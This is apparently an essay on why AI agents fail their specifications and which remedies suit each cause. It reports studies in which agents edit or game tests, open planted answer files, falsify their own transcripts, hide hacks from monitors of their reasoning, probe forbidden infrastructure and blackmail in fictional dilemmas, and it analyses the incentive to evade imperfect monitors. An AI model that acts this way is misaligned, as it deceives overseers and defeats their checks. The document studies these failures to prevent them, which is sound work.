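| Departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan | 763 | 11.5% | Not if the user had approved a plan |
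| Used far more resources than expected | 603 | 9.1% | Yes, if the user set no limit |
| Acted outside the task | 498 | 7.5% | Often |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% | Often |
| Passed the check and missed the point | 127 | 1.9% | Often |
| Bypassed a security control | 88 | 1.3% | Sometimes |
| Asked for permission needlessly | 81 | 1.2% | Sometimes |

In 863 reports, agents ignored instructions that users had given them, which is evidence against tracing most failures to what people leave out. Together with departures from an expected course, these make up 1,626 reports, or about a quarter. By contrast, agents acting outside the task, not asking first or missing the point of a check make up 901 reports, or about 14%.

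These shares of complaints are a poor measure of how often each failure happens. Mittal and colleagues showed survey participants example scenarios and asked which failures they had met. The resulting ranking had almost no relation to the ranking on Reddit (a correlation of 0.03, where 1 would mean the same order). People may post about an ignored instruction because it is infuriating. They may also misremember how clear they were, and a classifier reading the post has only their account. The share of complaints about ignored instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21% between January 2025 and June 2026, possibly because models got better at following instructions and users then gave them larger jobs.

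### Adding the missing instruction

Experimenters can apply the source test to omitted context by adding the missing words and running the same agent again. If the failure continues, the omission was not the source, or at least not the only one.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports two experiments of this kind. In one, a model had to complete a set of written tasks and save the answers, but the file describing one task was empty. Models often made up an answer because a loose automatic check would accept it. When the researchers told them to skip any task they could not solve, the rate of made-up answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok, where it fell to 7%. The main problem seems to have been that the original instructions did not say models could skip a task.

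The same kind of permission helped less in two coding settings, where one of the tests a program had to pass was wrong. Across these impossible tasks, offering a way out greatly reduced gaming in OpenAI's and xAI's models, but in the others it had no effect or slightly increased gaming.

In the second experiment, the researchers explicitly forbade the exploit, for example by telling models not to write code that merely reproduced the expected test results. This reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely done it to begin with. Gaming almost disappeared in a setting where models could reach a sales quota by recording invalid sales, but it declined only a little in the coding settings. Users would probably see smaller effects, because they rarely know in advance which exploit to forbid.

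*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used much more general reminders. It gave agents difficult assignments in settings that imply honest work, such as a job interview or a competition, and planted clues to a shortcut. For instance, an agent asked to work out where a photograph was taken could find a file containing the coordinates. Finding the clue did not count as cheating, but trying to read the file did. Across ten kinds of task, the average score ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

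For four of the agents, the researchers then added either "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work" or "Don't cheat!" to the prompt. The scores are averages over the ten kinds of task. Nine kinds are scored by cheating rate, and the tenth by how far an agent shifts its estimates towards the user's views.

| Agent | Original prompt | With "own work" | With "Don't cheat!" | Reduction with "Don't cheat!" |
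|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 4.2% | 2.8% | 94% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.0% | 16.3% | 13.1% | 72% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 36.7% | 22.0% | 17.0% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 79.6% | 58.9% | 21% |

The absence of "Don't cheat!" explains almost all of GPT-6 Astra's cheating but little of Gemini's, so the source of a failure depends on the model as well as the instruction. The effect of adding the sentence also varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With it, Claude Fable 5.1 went from always cheating to never cheating when preparing documents for clients, but it still opened a planted proof in 60% of the mathematics episodes.

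The reminder worked surprisingly well, given that it contains almost no information. Some of the tasks already prohibited computing with code. In one group of them, GPT-6 Astra cheated every time without the reminder, either by using code or by reading a planted answer key that the prompt did not mention. Adding "Don't cheat!" reduced the cheating rate to 5% without naming either act. Perhaps the words made the agent give more weight to an expectation it had already inferred. Phan and colleagues point out that an explicit prohibition also signals that someone may be checking.

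This still counts as omitted context at the instruction level. The specifier wanted honest work but asked only for the best score, and asking for honest work as well would have closed the gap. A human job candidate would have worked honestly without being told to. GPT-6 Astra did not, which suggests that its training also contributed, since a failure can have sources at both the instruction and training levels.

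Even a small change in a prompt's wording can reduce cheating. In one chess test, agents could secretly consult a chess engine. The original prompt stated that the researchers wanted to measure the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do by its own play. Changing that sentence to ask about the agent's ability against "other players" cut cheating from 90% to 15% for GPT-6 Astra and from 30% to 0% for Claude Fable 5.1, with 20 games in each condition. The original wording arguably left agents unsure whether the evaluators wanted to see chess skill or a win by any means.

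In a related test after the break-in, OpenAI ran its models on ExploitGym with the system prompt and software of its coding product, Codex. They became more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems. The Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, so the improvement may mean that the original test's instructions left out something important. But the software changed too, and that alone can have a large effect. When Phan and colleagues moved Muse Spark 1.3 from its maker's software to a general-purpose alternative, its cheating rate rose from 42% to 97%. OpenAI would need to change only the prompt to find out how much of the improvement came from it.

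### When a specific boundary works

In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) tested whether an agent that ignores one reminder might still obey a better one. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, a set of software repairs in which a test contradicts the description of what the program should do, so an agent can pass only by changing the test or writing incorrect code. Zhang told agents not to modify the tests and gave them alternatives, such as stopping, refusing or referring the problem to a person. Some agents also read that another agent had changed the test and either had or had not been punished for it.

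GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did not change a protected test in any of the 150 valid episodes under these conditions. They changed one in 3 of 52 episodes when a forged message claimed that someone in authority had approved the change. In one of those three, Gemini restored the test on its next turn.

Gemini obeyed the rule in all 40 of its episodes that contained no forged message, but "Don't cheat!" had reduced its CheatBench score by only a fifth. The instructions may explain the difference. Zhang's agents were told which files they could not touch and what to do when they got stuck. Most of the CheatBench tasks named no forbidden file, and several offered no honest way to succeed. In the writing task, for example, the checker accepted only text that closely matched another candidate's entry. Omission may therefore still contribute to a failure that persists after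 a vague reminder.

The comparison is limited because Zhang used only seven tasks and allowed at most 50 turns, while some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran for days among hundreds of others. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved well in the short experiment, even when it read that a peer had got away with breaking the rule, but it was one of the models that took part in the real incident. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board when they had more room to reason, so a short test may end before any misbehavior starts.

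### Agents that can state the intention

The hardest cases to classify are those in which the agent writes down what the specifier wanted and then does something else. In one CheatBench task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its ability. After the checker had rejected seven designs, it searched for a colleague's submitted work. It reasoned that using this work would misrepresent its abilities and that it should not look at the file, then opened the file in its next step. The published excerpt ends there, so it does not show whether the agent used what it read.

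The agents in the Hugging Face incident left similar evidence on a larger scale. At least 20% of those that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% succeeded in falsifying small parts of them as tests. The agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, and the investigators saw no sign that they were trying to fool people. An agent that wants to hide how it got an answer has evidently worked out that the specifier would reject the method, so it would have learned nothing new from more context about the intended method.

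In CheatBench, agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated in 74.6% of episodes, compared with 62.3% for the rest. I doubt that the suspicion made them cheat more. An agent has to find an opportunity to cheat before it can suspect that someone planted it, and agents that explore more have more chances to do both. The figures are still evidence against the idea that agents cheat only because they misunderstand their situation.

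Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of why an agent acts. A model may write a sentence about honesty because such sentences usually appear in that kind of text, and the sentence may have little influence on its next action. This weakens the claim that the agent "knew" in the way a person would. The source still isn't omission, because the agent had the information either way.

At the instruction level, none of the four sources explains an agent that could state the rule and would have broken it even if the user had spelled it out. Such an agent pursued something other than what the specifier stated.

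### Whether the four sources apply to training

The natural reply is that the specification failure happened earlier, when the developer rewarded the wrong behaviour. On this view, a model that cheats in an evaluation is doing what its training rewarded, and the specifier is the developer, who had intended something else.

OpenAI has direct evidence for part of this. The agent that copied the hidden library and the agent that changed the time of the post both earned rewards for it, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also reviewed the training of the model behind most of the break-in and found that cheating and attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure became more common as training went on.

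*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compares four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the later model gamed its objective more often, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings, which resemble the tasks developers commonly use for such training, and 43% elsewhere. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to game anything.

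None of this is a source test at the training level, which would mean correcting the flawed tasks or rewards, training the same model again and checking whether it still cheats. In roughly the reverse experiment, which Phan and colleagues cite, Anthropic researchers trained a model on deliberately vulnerable tasks, and it learned to attack outside systems in simulated evaluations for higher rewards. So flawed training can produce this behaviour, though it may have other causes.

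Three of the four sources have plausible counterparts in training. False beliefs about the world have the clearest counterpart. OpenAI thought its training tasks were solvable and its hidden answers secure, but in some cases it was wrong. OpenAI says it is hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended at the scale of its training runs.

False beliefs about the agent are also likely, but they are harder to separate from goal misgeneralisation. OpenAI rewarded models for cooperating through its official tool, and it thinks this led them to cooperate through improvised channels as well. The reward was correct for the behaviour it was meant to encourage, so the first messages through improvised channels were misgeneralisation. Once such messages helped agents earn rewards in later training, the feedback itself was incorrect. Shah and colleagues' distinction between correct and incorrect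 feedback therefore puts the same habit in a different category a few weeks after it began.

Omitted context fits awkwardly as the source. A reward that checks only the final answer leaves out how the agent should get it, which the developers certainly cared about, but they already knew about this gap. OpenAI has studied reward hacking for a decade and says it has patched most of the cases it found. It adds that developers sometimes want an intelligent agent to take an unexpected shortcut, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from reward hacking. Like the researchers who trained NetHack agents on the game's score, OpenAI's developers had no reliable way to fill the gap, so pointing it out would not have helped.

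None of these incidents seems to involve a change in preferences. OpenAI trained models to persist and gave them large budgets to do so, and it now warns that persistence can amplify misalignment. It still values persistence but has learned more about the consequences.

The training-level reply has its own weakness. Training shapes everything a model does, so "the developer must have rewarded it" can explain any failure. The explanation is informative only when someone can point to a reward that favoured the behaviour. OpenAI can do this for the copied library. Anthropic could do it for a training run it rolled back, where, Phan and colleagues report, agents had learned to satisfy a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In the case of Claude Opus 5 and its colleague's protein designs, nobody outside Anthropic can say which rewards, if any, taught the model to open the file.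 Until someone can, it is better not to assign that failure a source.

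## Which mitigation fits which source

Each source of specification failure calls for a different remedy. The table includes transcription errors as a fifth source.

| Source | Remedy | Information it needs | If the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about the agent | Show the specifier what the agent can do and how it would pursue the objective, for example in a trial run | What the specifier expects of the agent, and an accurate record of its abilities and permissions | The specifier learns something true and gives the same instruction again |
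| False belief about the world | Have the agent check the premise, report what it finds and ask about the goal | The facts of the situation, and what the request is for | The agent second-guesses people who were right |
| Omitted context | Ask, look for clues in the surroundings, or leave unmentioned things alone | Something the specifier knows but has not mentioned | A mistaken specifier repeats the mistake in more detail |
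| Preference change | Ask again, set an expiry date, or limit how far the agent may influence the person | What the person wants now, and what they would have wanted without the agent | The person answers needless questions, or drops a rule they had made for moments of weakness |
| Transcription error | Compare the objective the agent received with a plain statement of what the specifier meant | The objective the specifier meant to give | The check passes and everyone trusts a bad objective |

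The remedies differ mainly because the missing information is in different places. If the specifier left out context, they have it. If they are wrong about the world, the agent may have to find it. If the user will change their mind next month, nobody has it yet, so the agent has to check with them again later.

### Three wrong pairings

Clarifying questions can make a mistaken request more precise, as they would for the programmer who wanted a package reinstalled. If the user who thinks the folder holds only old logs answers several questions about which files to delete, the agent ends up with a detailed, confirmed order to delete irreplaceable records. A person checking the agent's work would reasonably trust this order more than the vague original.

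Another mistake is to infer one fixed preference for someone whose preferences have changed. Suppose an agent offers to order coffee every month. The user accepts nine times, gives up coffee and then declines three times. The agent assumes that the user's preference never changes and that their answers are somewhat random. In the usual model of noisy choice, with β = 1, the user accepts with probability eʳ/(1 + eʳ), where r is how much they value coffee over no coffee. The best fit to nine acceptances out of twelve is a probability of 75%, so r = ln 3, or about 1.1. The agent concludes that the user still likes coffee and answered carelessly three times. The user would have to decline six more times before r fell to zero.

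A longer history makes this worse, although more data is the obvious way to fix a poor estimate. The agent could give recent answers more weight, but this would mislead it if the user declined only because they wrongly thought there was coffee in the cupboard.

Developers can also mistake an incomplete instruction for a model that won't behave. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. For example, one function was supposed to ignore case and punctuation when recognising palindromes, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The researchers told agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said they would accept a task when all its tests passed.

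Two Claude models never cheated. The other five cheated in 65% to 100% of their episodes, either by editing the test file or by writing code to satisfy the bad test. In 97% of the 467 cheating episodes, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning, and in 34% it called its own approach a hack or cheating. A developer might conclude that the models knew what to do and needed closer supervision.

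Telling agents that a human auditor would review every file change reduced cheating from 95% to 43% for Kimi K3 and from 97% to 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but barely changed it in the other three models. Ozer and Nti also told agents in a short instruction that the specification takes priority, that they should leave a contradictory test failing, and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. No model cheated in any of the 280 episodes with this instruction.

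The agents evidently lacked context about which of two incompatible demands mattered more. The experiment was an exploratory addition to the study, and its instruction described the right response to the exact conflict in the tasks, so a more general rule would probably help less. In practice, someone who writes a test that contradicts the specification usually thinks the two agree, which is a false belief about the world. The same instruction could help them too, because they can give it without knowing which test is wrong.

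Stating the priority fixed the cheating on these tasks, but a developer would still want to know why some agents hid what they had done, which the missing priority does not explain. In 159 of the cheating episodes (34%), the agent had recognised the conflict, but its report either omitted the conflict or misrepresented the code. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.7-Plus each cheated in 83 of 120 episodes, but Kimi K3 always disclosed its special treatment of the bad test at least partly.

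### Fixes that remove only the symptom

Treating the symptom of a failure can hide it, whereas a remedy for the wrong source usually leaves it visible. Google discovered this after a training penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the effect in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of short forum posts.

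The training run was small and not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% figure counts words, so it overstates the fall in openly discussed hacks. If hacks rose by the same 26% as their visible features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end. Silent hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked the model's vocabulary would have thought the problem had more than halved when it had grown.

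In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacking, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in hacking, which may have had other causes. Penalising mentions of hacking did not make the tasks harder to cheat on.

Penalising the behaviour itself can work when the designer knows every way the agent could misbehave. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small grid in which a robot can either carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The robot earns reward for each cell that doesn't look dirty to a sensor. A robot trained on this reward covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none.

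Osei then penalised the robot for covering dirt and for still holding a piece when time ran out. In this grid, these are the only two ways to satisfy the sensor without cleaning, so

improvement in sensor score = pieces delivered + penalised acts

If a hard limit allowed at most K penalised acts, the robot would have to deliver at least as many pieces as the improvement in its sensor score minus K. Osei proved this guarantee but trained the robot with an ordinary penalty. The retrained robot stopped using the rug but delivered only two of the four pieces and was still holding a third at the end.

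The retrained robot also learned from recorded examples of honest cleaning, so the penalty was not the only change. In an earlier version of the experiment, new data overwrote these examples during training, and the robot's real performance slipped back towards that of the original. More importantly, Osei built both exploits into the grid, so the list of exploits was complete. Designers of real systems often face a specification failure because they don't have such a list.

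### Giving reasons in training

Developers can also use training to convey more of what they want. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Reasons can cover situations that a rule leaves out. An agent told only "never delete the 2021 records" might overwrite them. If it also knows that auditors may ask for the records, it can work out that overwriting them is just as bad.

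Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether reasons help in training. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of example responses, then gave them fictional dilemmas in which they could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
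| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with an assistant that behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics and values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of these | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The assistant behaves well in every example, so the drop from 15% to 3% came mostly from better explanations of its behaviour. The assistant wrote these explanations for the user, since the researchers had turned off its private reasoning. The quality of the explanations mattered in the advice data too. When the researchers skipped the step where Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate of misaligned responses rose to 19%.

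The model that learned from advice also did better on a broader test of alignment than those trained on similar dilemmas. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and it then almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues describe training on such dilemmas as a narrow fix for a symptom.

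The researchers considered three explanations for the original blackmail. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training might have encouraged it, or safety training might not have covered this kind of situation. They now think the third explanation is largely correct, because nearly all the safety training consisted of conversations without tools. Adding descriptions of tools to these conversations made the model improve faster, even though it never needed the tools.

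The developers may have expected good behaviour in conversation to carry over to agents with tools, which would be a false belief about the agent. But the feedback was correct for the cases it covered, so the failure resembles goal misgeneralisation more than specification failure. This may also be why giving reasons helps. Many motives could lead an assistant to refuse to blackmail someone, and the refusal alone doesn't favour the right one, but an explanation rules out some of the others.

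Stating the conflict between a goal and a rule may also help at the instruction level. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares agents ordered to reach a target with agents given only an incentive to reach it. It describes several cases in which the order was safer because it made the conflict obvious enough for the agent to refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused an order to meet a billing target by exaggerating patients' treatment, but with only a financial incentive, it rewrote the programs that assign and check billing codes. These cases are exceptions, so they don't show that orders are safer in general.

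Teaching a model reasons is unlikely to protect it from a reward that favours cheating. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in an environment that encourages it. They found that the benefits lasted through further reinforcement learning, but this training was aimed at making the model harmless. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* similarly acknowledges that the researchers did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

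*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) explains why such training could undo the benefits. In its analysis, an agent gains reward for completing a mission and loses some if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose that success adds 1 to the reward, getting caught subtracts 2, and the agent succeeds 20% of the time with honest work and 90% by breaking the rule. If the monitor catches a violation with probability p, the average reward is 0.2 for honest work and 0.9 − 2p for breaking the rule. Breaking the rule therefore yields more reward on average whenever p is below 35%.

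Training can also teach the agent to evade the monitor, which lowers p. The agent then has a reason to treat the rule as an obstacle, although a person would read it as evidence of what the designer wants. Baum adds that an agent may learn to respect rules only in contexts that resemble alignment training. A better monitor raises p, but the agent still has this incentive for any violation it can hide.

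### Permitting a shortcut during training

If developers can't remove every exploit from their training tasks, they can tell the model during training that using one is allowed. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported on a model that learned to hack real coding tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways, including by attempting sabotage. When they told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, it still learned to hack, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

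A plausible explanation is that the permission removes a contradiction between the instruction and the reward. A model rewarded for doing something it believes is forbidden may learn to disregard what people want. If the act is allowed, the model can learn to do it without learning to disobey.

Permission to hack does not fix the reward, however. Developers end up with a model that is good at hacking and have to trust it not to hack once the permission is gone. The method suits a coding exercise in a sealed test environment better than a task where the shortcut does real damage. It also misrepresents what the developers want, since they would still prefer an honest solution.

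Kutasov and colleagues tried the opposite combination. They preceded examples of good behaviour with a prompt telling the model to stop at nothing, and report that this reduced misalignment further. The model presumably learned to behave well even when instructed otherwise.

### Safeguards that do not require a diagnosis

Nobody can diagnose a failure before it happens, so agents also need safeguards that work whatever the source. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a theoretical argument for this. Most known reward hacking has been harmless, and designers can typically stop it by changing the objective. But the paper proves that, under certain conditions, making an objective safe for a sufficiently capable agent would take an impractical amount of information if the objective is fixed and depends only on outcomes. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities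 by the right amount prevents catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

Narrow permissions are a practical way to limit what an agent can do, and they would have saved the files in every version of the disk case. But permissions need testing, because specifiers can be wrong about them too, as OpenAI was before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Tight permissions can also make a task impossible and push an agent towards a workaround, as in OpenAI's spreadsheet case. Anyone who restricts an agent should check that it can still do the job, and tell it what to do if it can't.

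Reversible actions protect users even when everyone has misunderstood the situation. If the agent had moved the folder to an archive for 30 days, the user could have recovered the files a week later in all four versions of the disk case, including the one where they had changed their mind. The archive must be on another disk, which someone has to pay for, or the agent won't have freed any space. Keeping a copy may also be illegal if the user is deleting personal data at someone's request. An archive doesn't help if the user notices the loss after a year. Some actions also can't be reversed, such as sending an email or publishing a password.

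The effectiveness of an approval step depends more on the source of the failure than it may appear. A user who sees "Delete the contracts folder?" learns that the agent can reach the folder, and may remember the retention rule. A user who wrongly thinks the folder holds only logs will probably say yes unless the agent also shows what is inside. A user who won't want the files until next week will also say yes.

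Approval also takes the user's time and attention. If an agent proposes 100 actions a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, reviewing them all takes 50 minutes, and a user who has approved 99 harmless actions may not look closely at the last one. If ten of the actions delete, pay for or publish something, reviewing only those takes five minutes, but other safeguards then have to catch any harm from the other 90.

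A sensible starting point is to limit permissions to the current task, make destructive actions reversible where possible, and require a person's approval only for consequential actions that cannot be undone. That person then has few enough decisions to consider each one properly.

### Does classification by source divide the problem into parts?

A reader replying to the forum post *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* objects that looking for root causes does not help anyone plan. The post suggests checking the reward, the training environment and the learning algorithm for separate faults. The reader wants to divide AI safety into parts that would together solve the whole problem, preferably parts that are easier than the whole, such as specifying the right goal and getting the agent to adopt it. The post already raises the concern that its advice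 amounts to digging into the problem and fixing everything.

The four sources, together with transcription errors, come closer to such a division for specification failures. If a specifier has no relevant false beliefs, states everything they want, makes no transcription error and never changes their mind, an agent that satisfies the stated objective will produce what they intended. In this limited sense, eliminating all four sources and transcription errors would eliminate specification failures.

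Some parts of the problem are no easier than the whole, though. A developer can test for a reversed sign in an afternoon, but nobody can remove every false belief about the world or write down everything they care about. Some designers also knowingly use a poor proxy, as with NetHack's score. Even a perfect specification would not eliminate goal misgeneralisation. The objection is therefore right that classifying failures by source does not provide a plan for AI safety as a whole.

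Classifying failures by source helps developers decide what to repair, especially if researchers can measure how much each cause contributes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, so that developers can address the root cause. If a developer found that most of the growth in cheating came from tasks with no honest solution, they would know to fix those tasks first. They would still have to find out why the designers had included those tasks, since the framework measures what happens in training and not what the designers believed.

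### Diagnosing a live failure

When an agent has just caused a failure, the first step is to stop it and save its logs, permissions and exact instruction. Before showing the specifier the logs, someone should also ask what they expected, because people find it hard to recall a false belief once they know the truth. The following order puts quick checks first, and checks for false beliefs before checks for omissions, because a false belief often explains an omission.

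1. Did the agent pursue the objective it received? If it understood the objective and did something else, the cause probably lies in training, and a longer instruction may not help.
2. Did it receive the objective that the specifier meant to give? If not, look for a coding slip or a wrong file name.
3. Did the specifier want this result when they gave the instruction? If so, they have changed their mind. For a standing instruction, find out when.
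4. Would the specifier have given a different instruction if they had known the facts? Tell them one fact at a time and ask them to restate the objective. If a fact changes their answer, decide whether the false belief was about the agent or the world.
5. Did they already know what was missing? Add it to the instruction and run the same agent several times in a safe copy of the environment.
6. If no single correction prevents the failure, would a combination do so? Try pairs of corrections, then look for a reward in training that favoured the behaviour.

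At the training level, Kutasov and colleagues recommend a similar process. Developers form a hypothesis about the root cause and test it, for example by training with and without a suspected environment. They then look for a fix that also works on tests unlike the training data, and watch for unexpected effects when they apply it at full scale. Testing on unfamiliar cases is worthwhile for instruction-level fixes too, because a sentence that prevents one failure may not prevent a slightly different one.

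In the support-ticket case, an investigator could quickly rule out the causes covered by the first three questions, then ask the manager what they thought "resolved" meant in the ticketing system. If the manager thought the system waited for the customer's confirmation, they should learn how it works before setting another target. If they expected the agent itself to wait, a trial run on a few old tickets would have revealed the mistake. If they simply never mentioned confirmation, adding it to the instruction may be enough.
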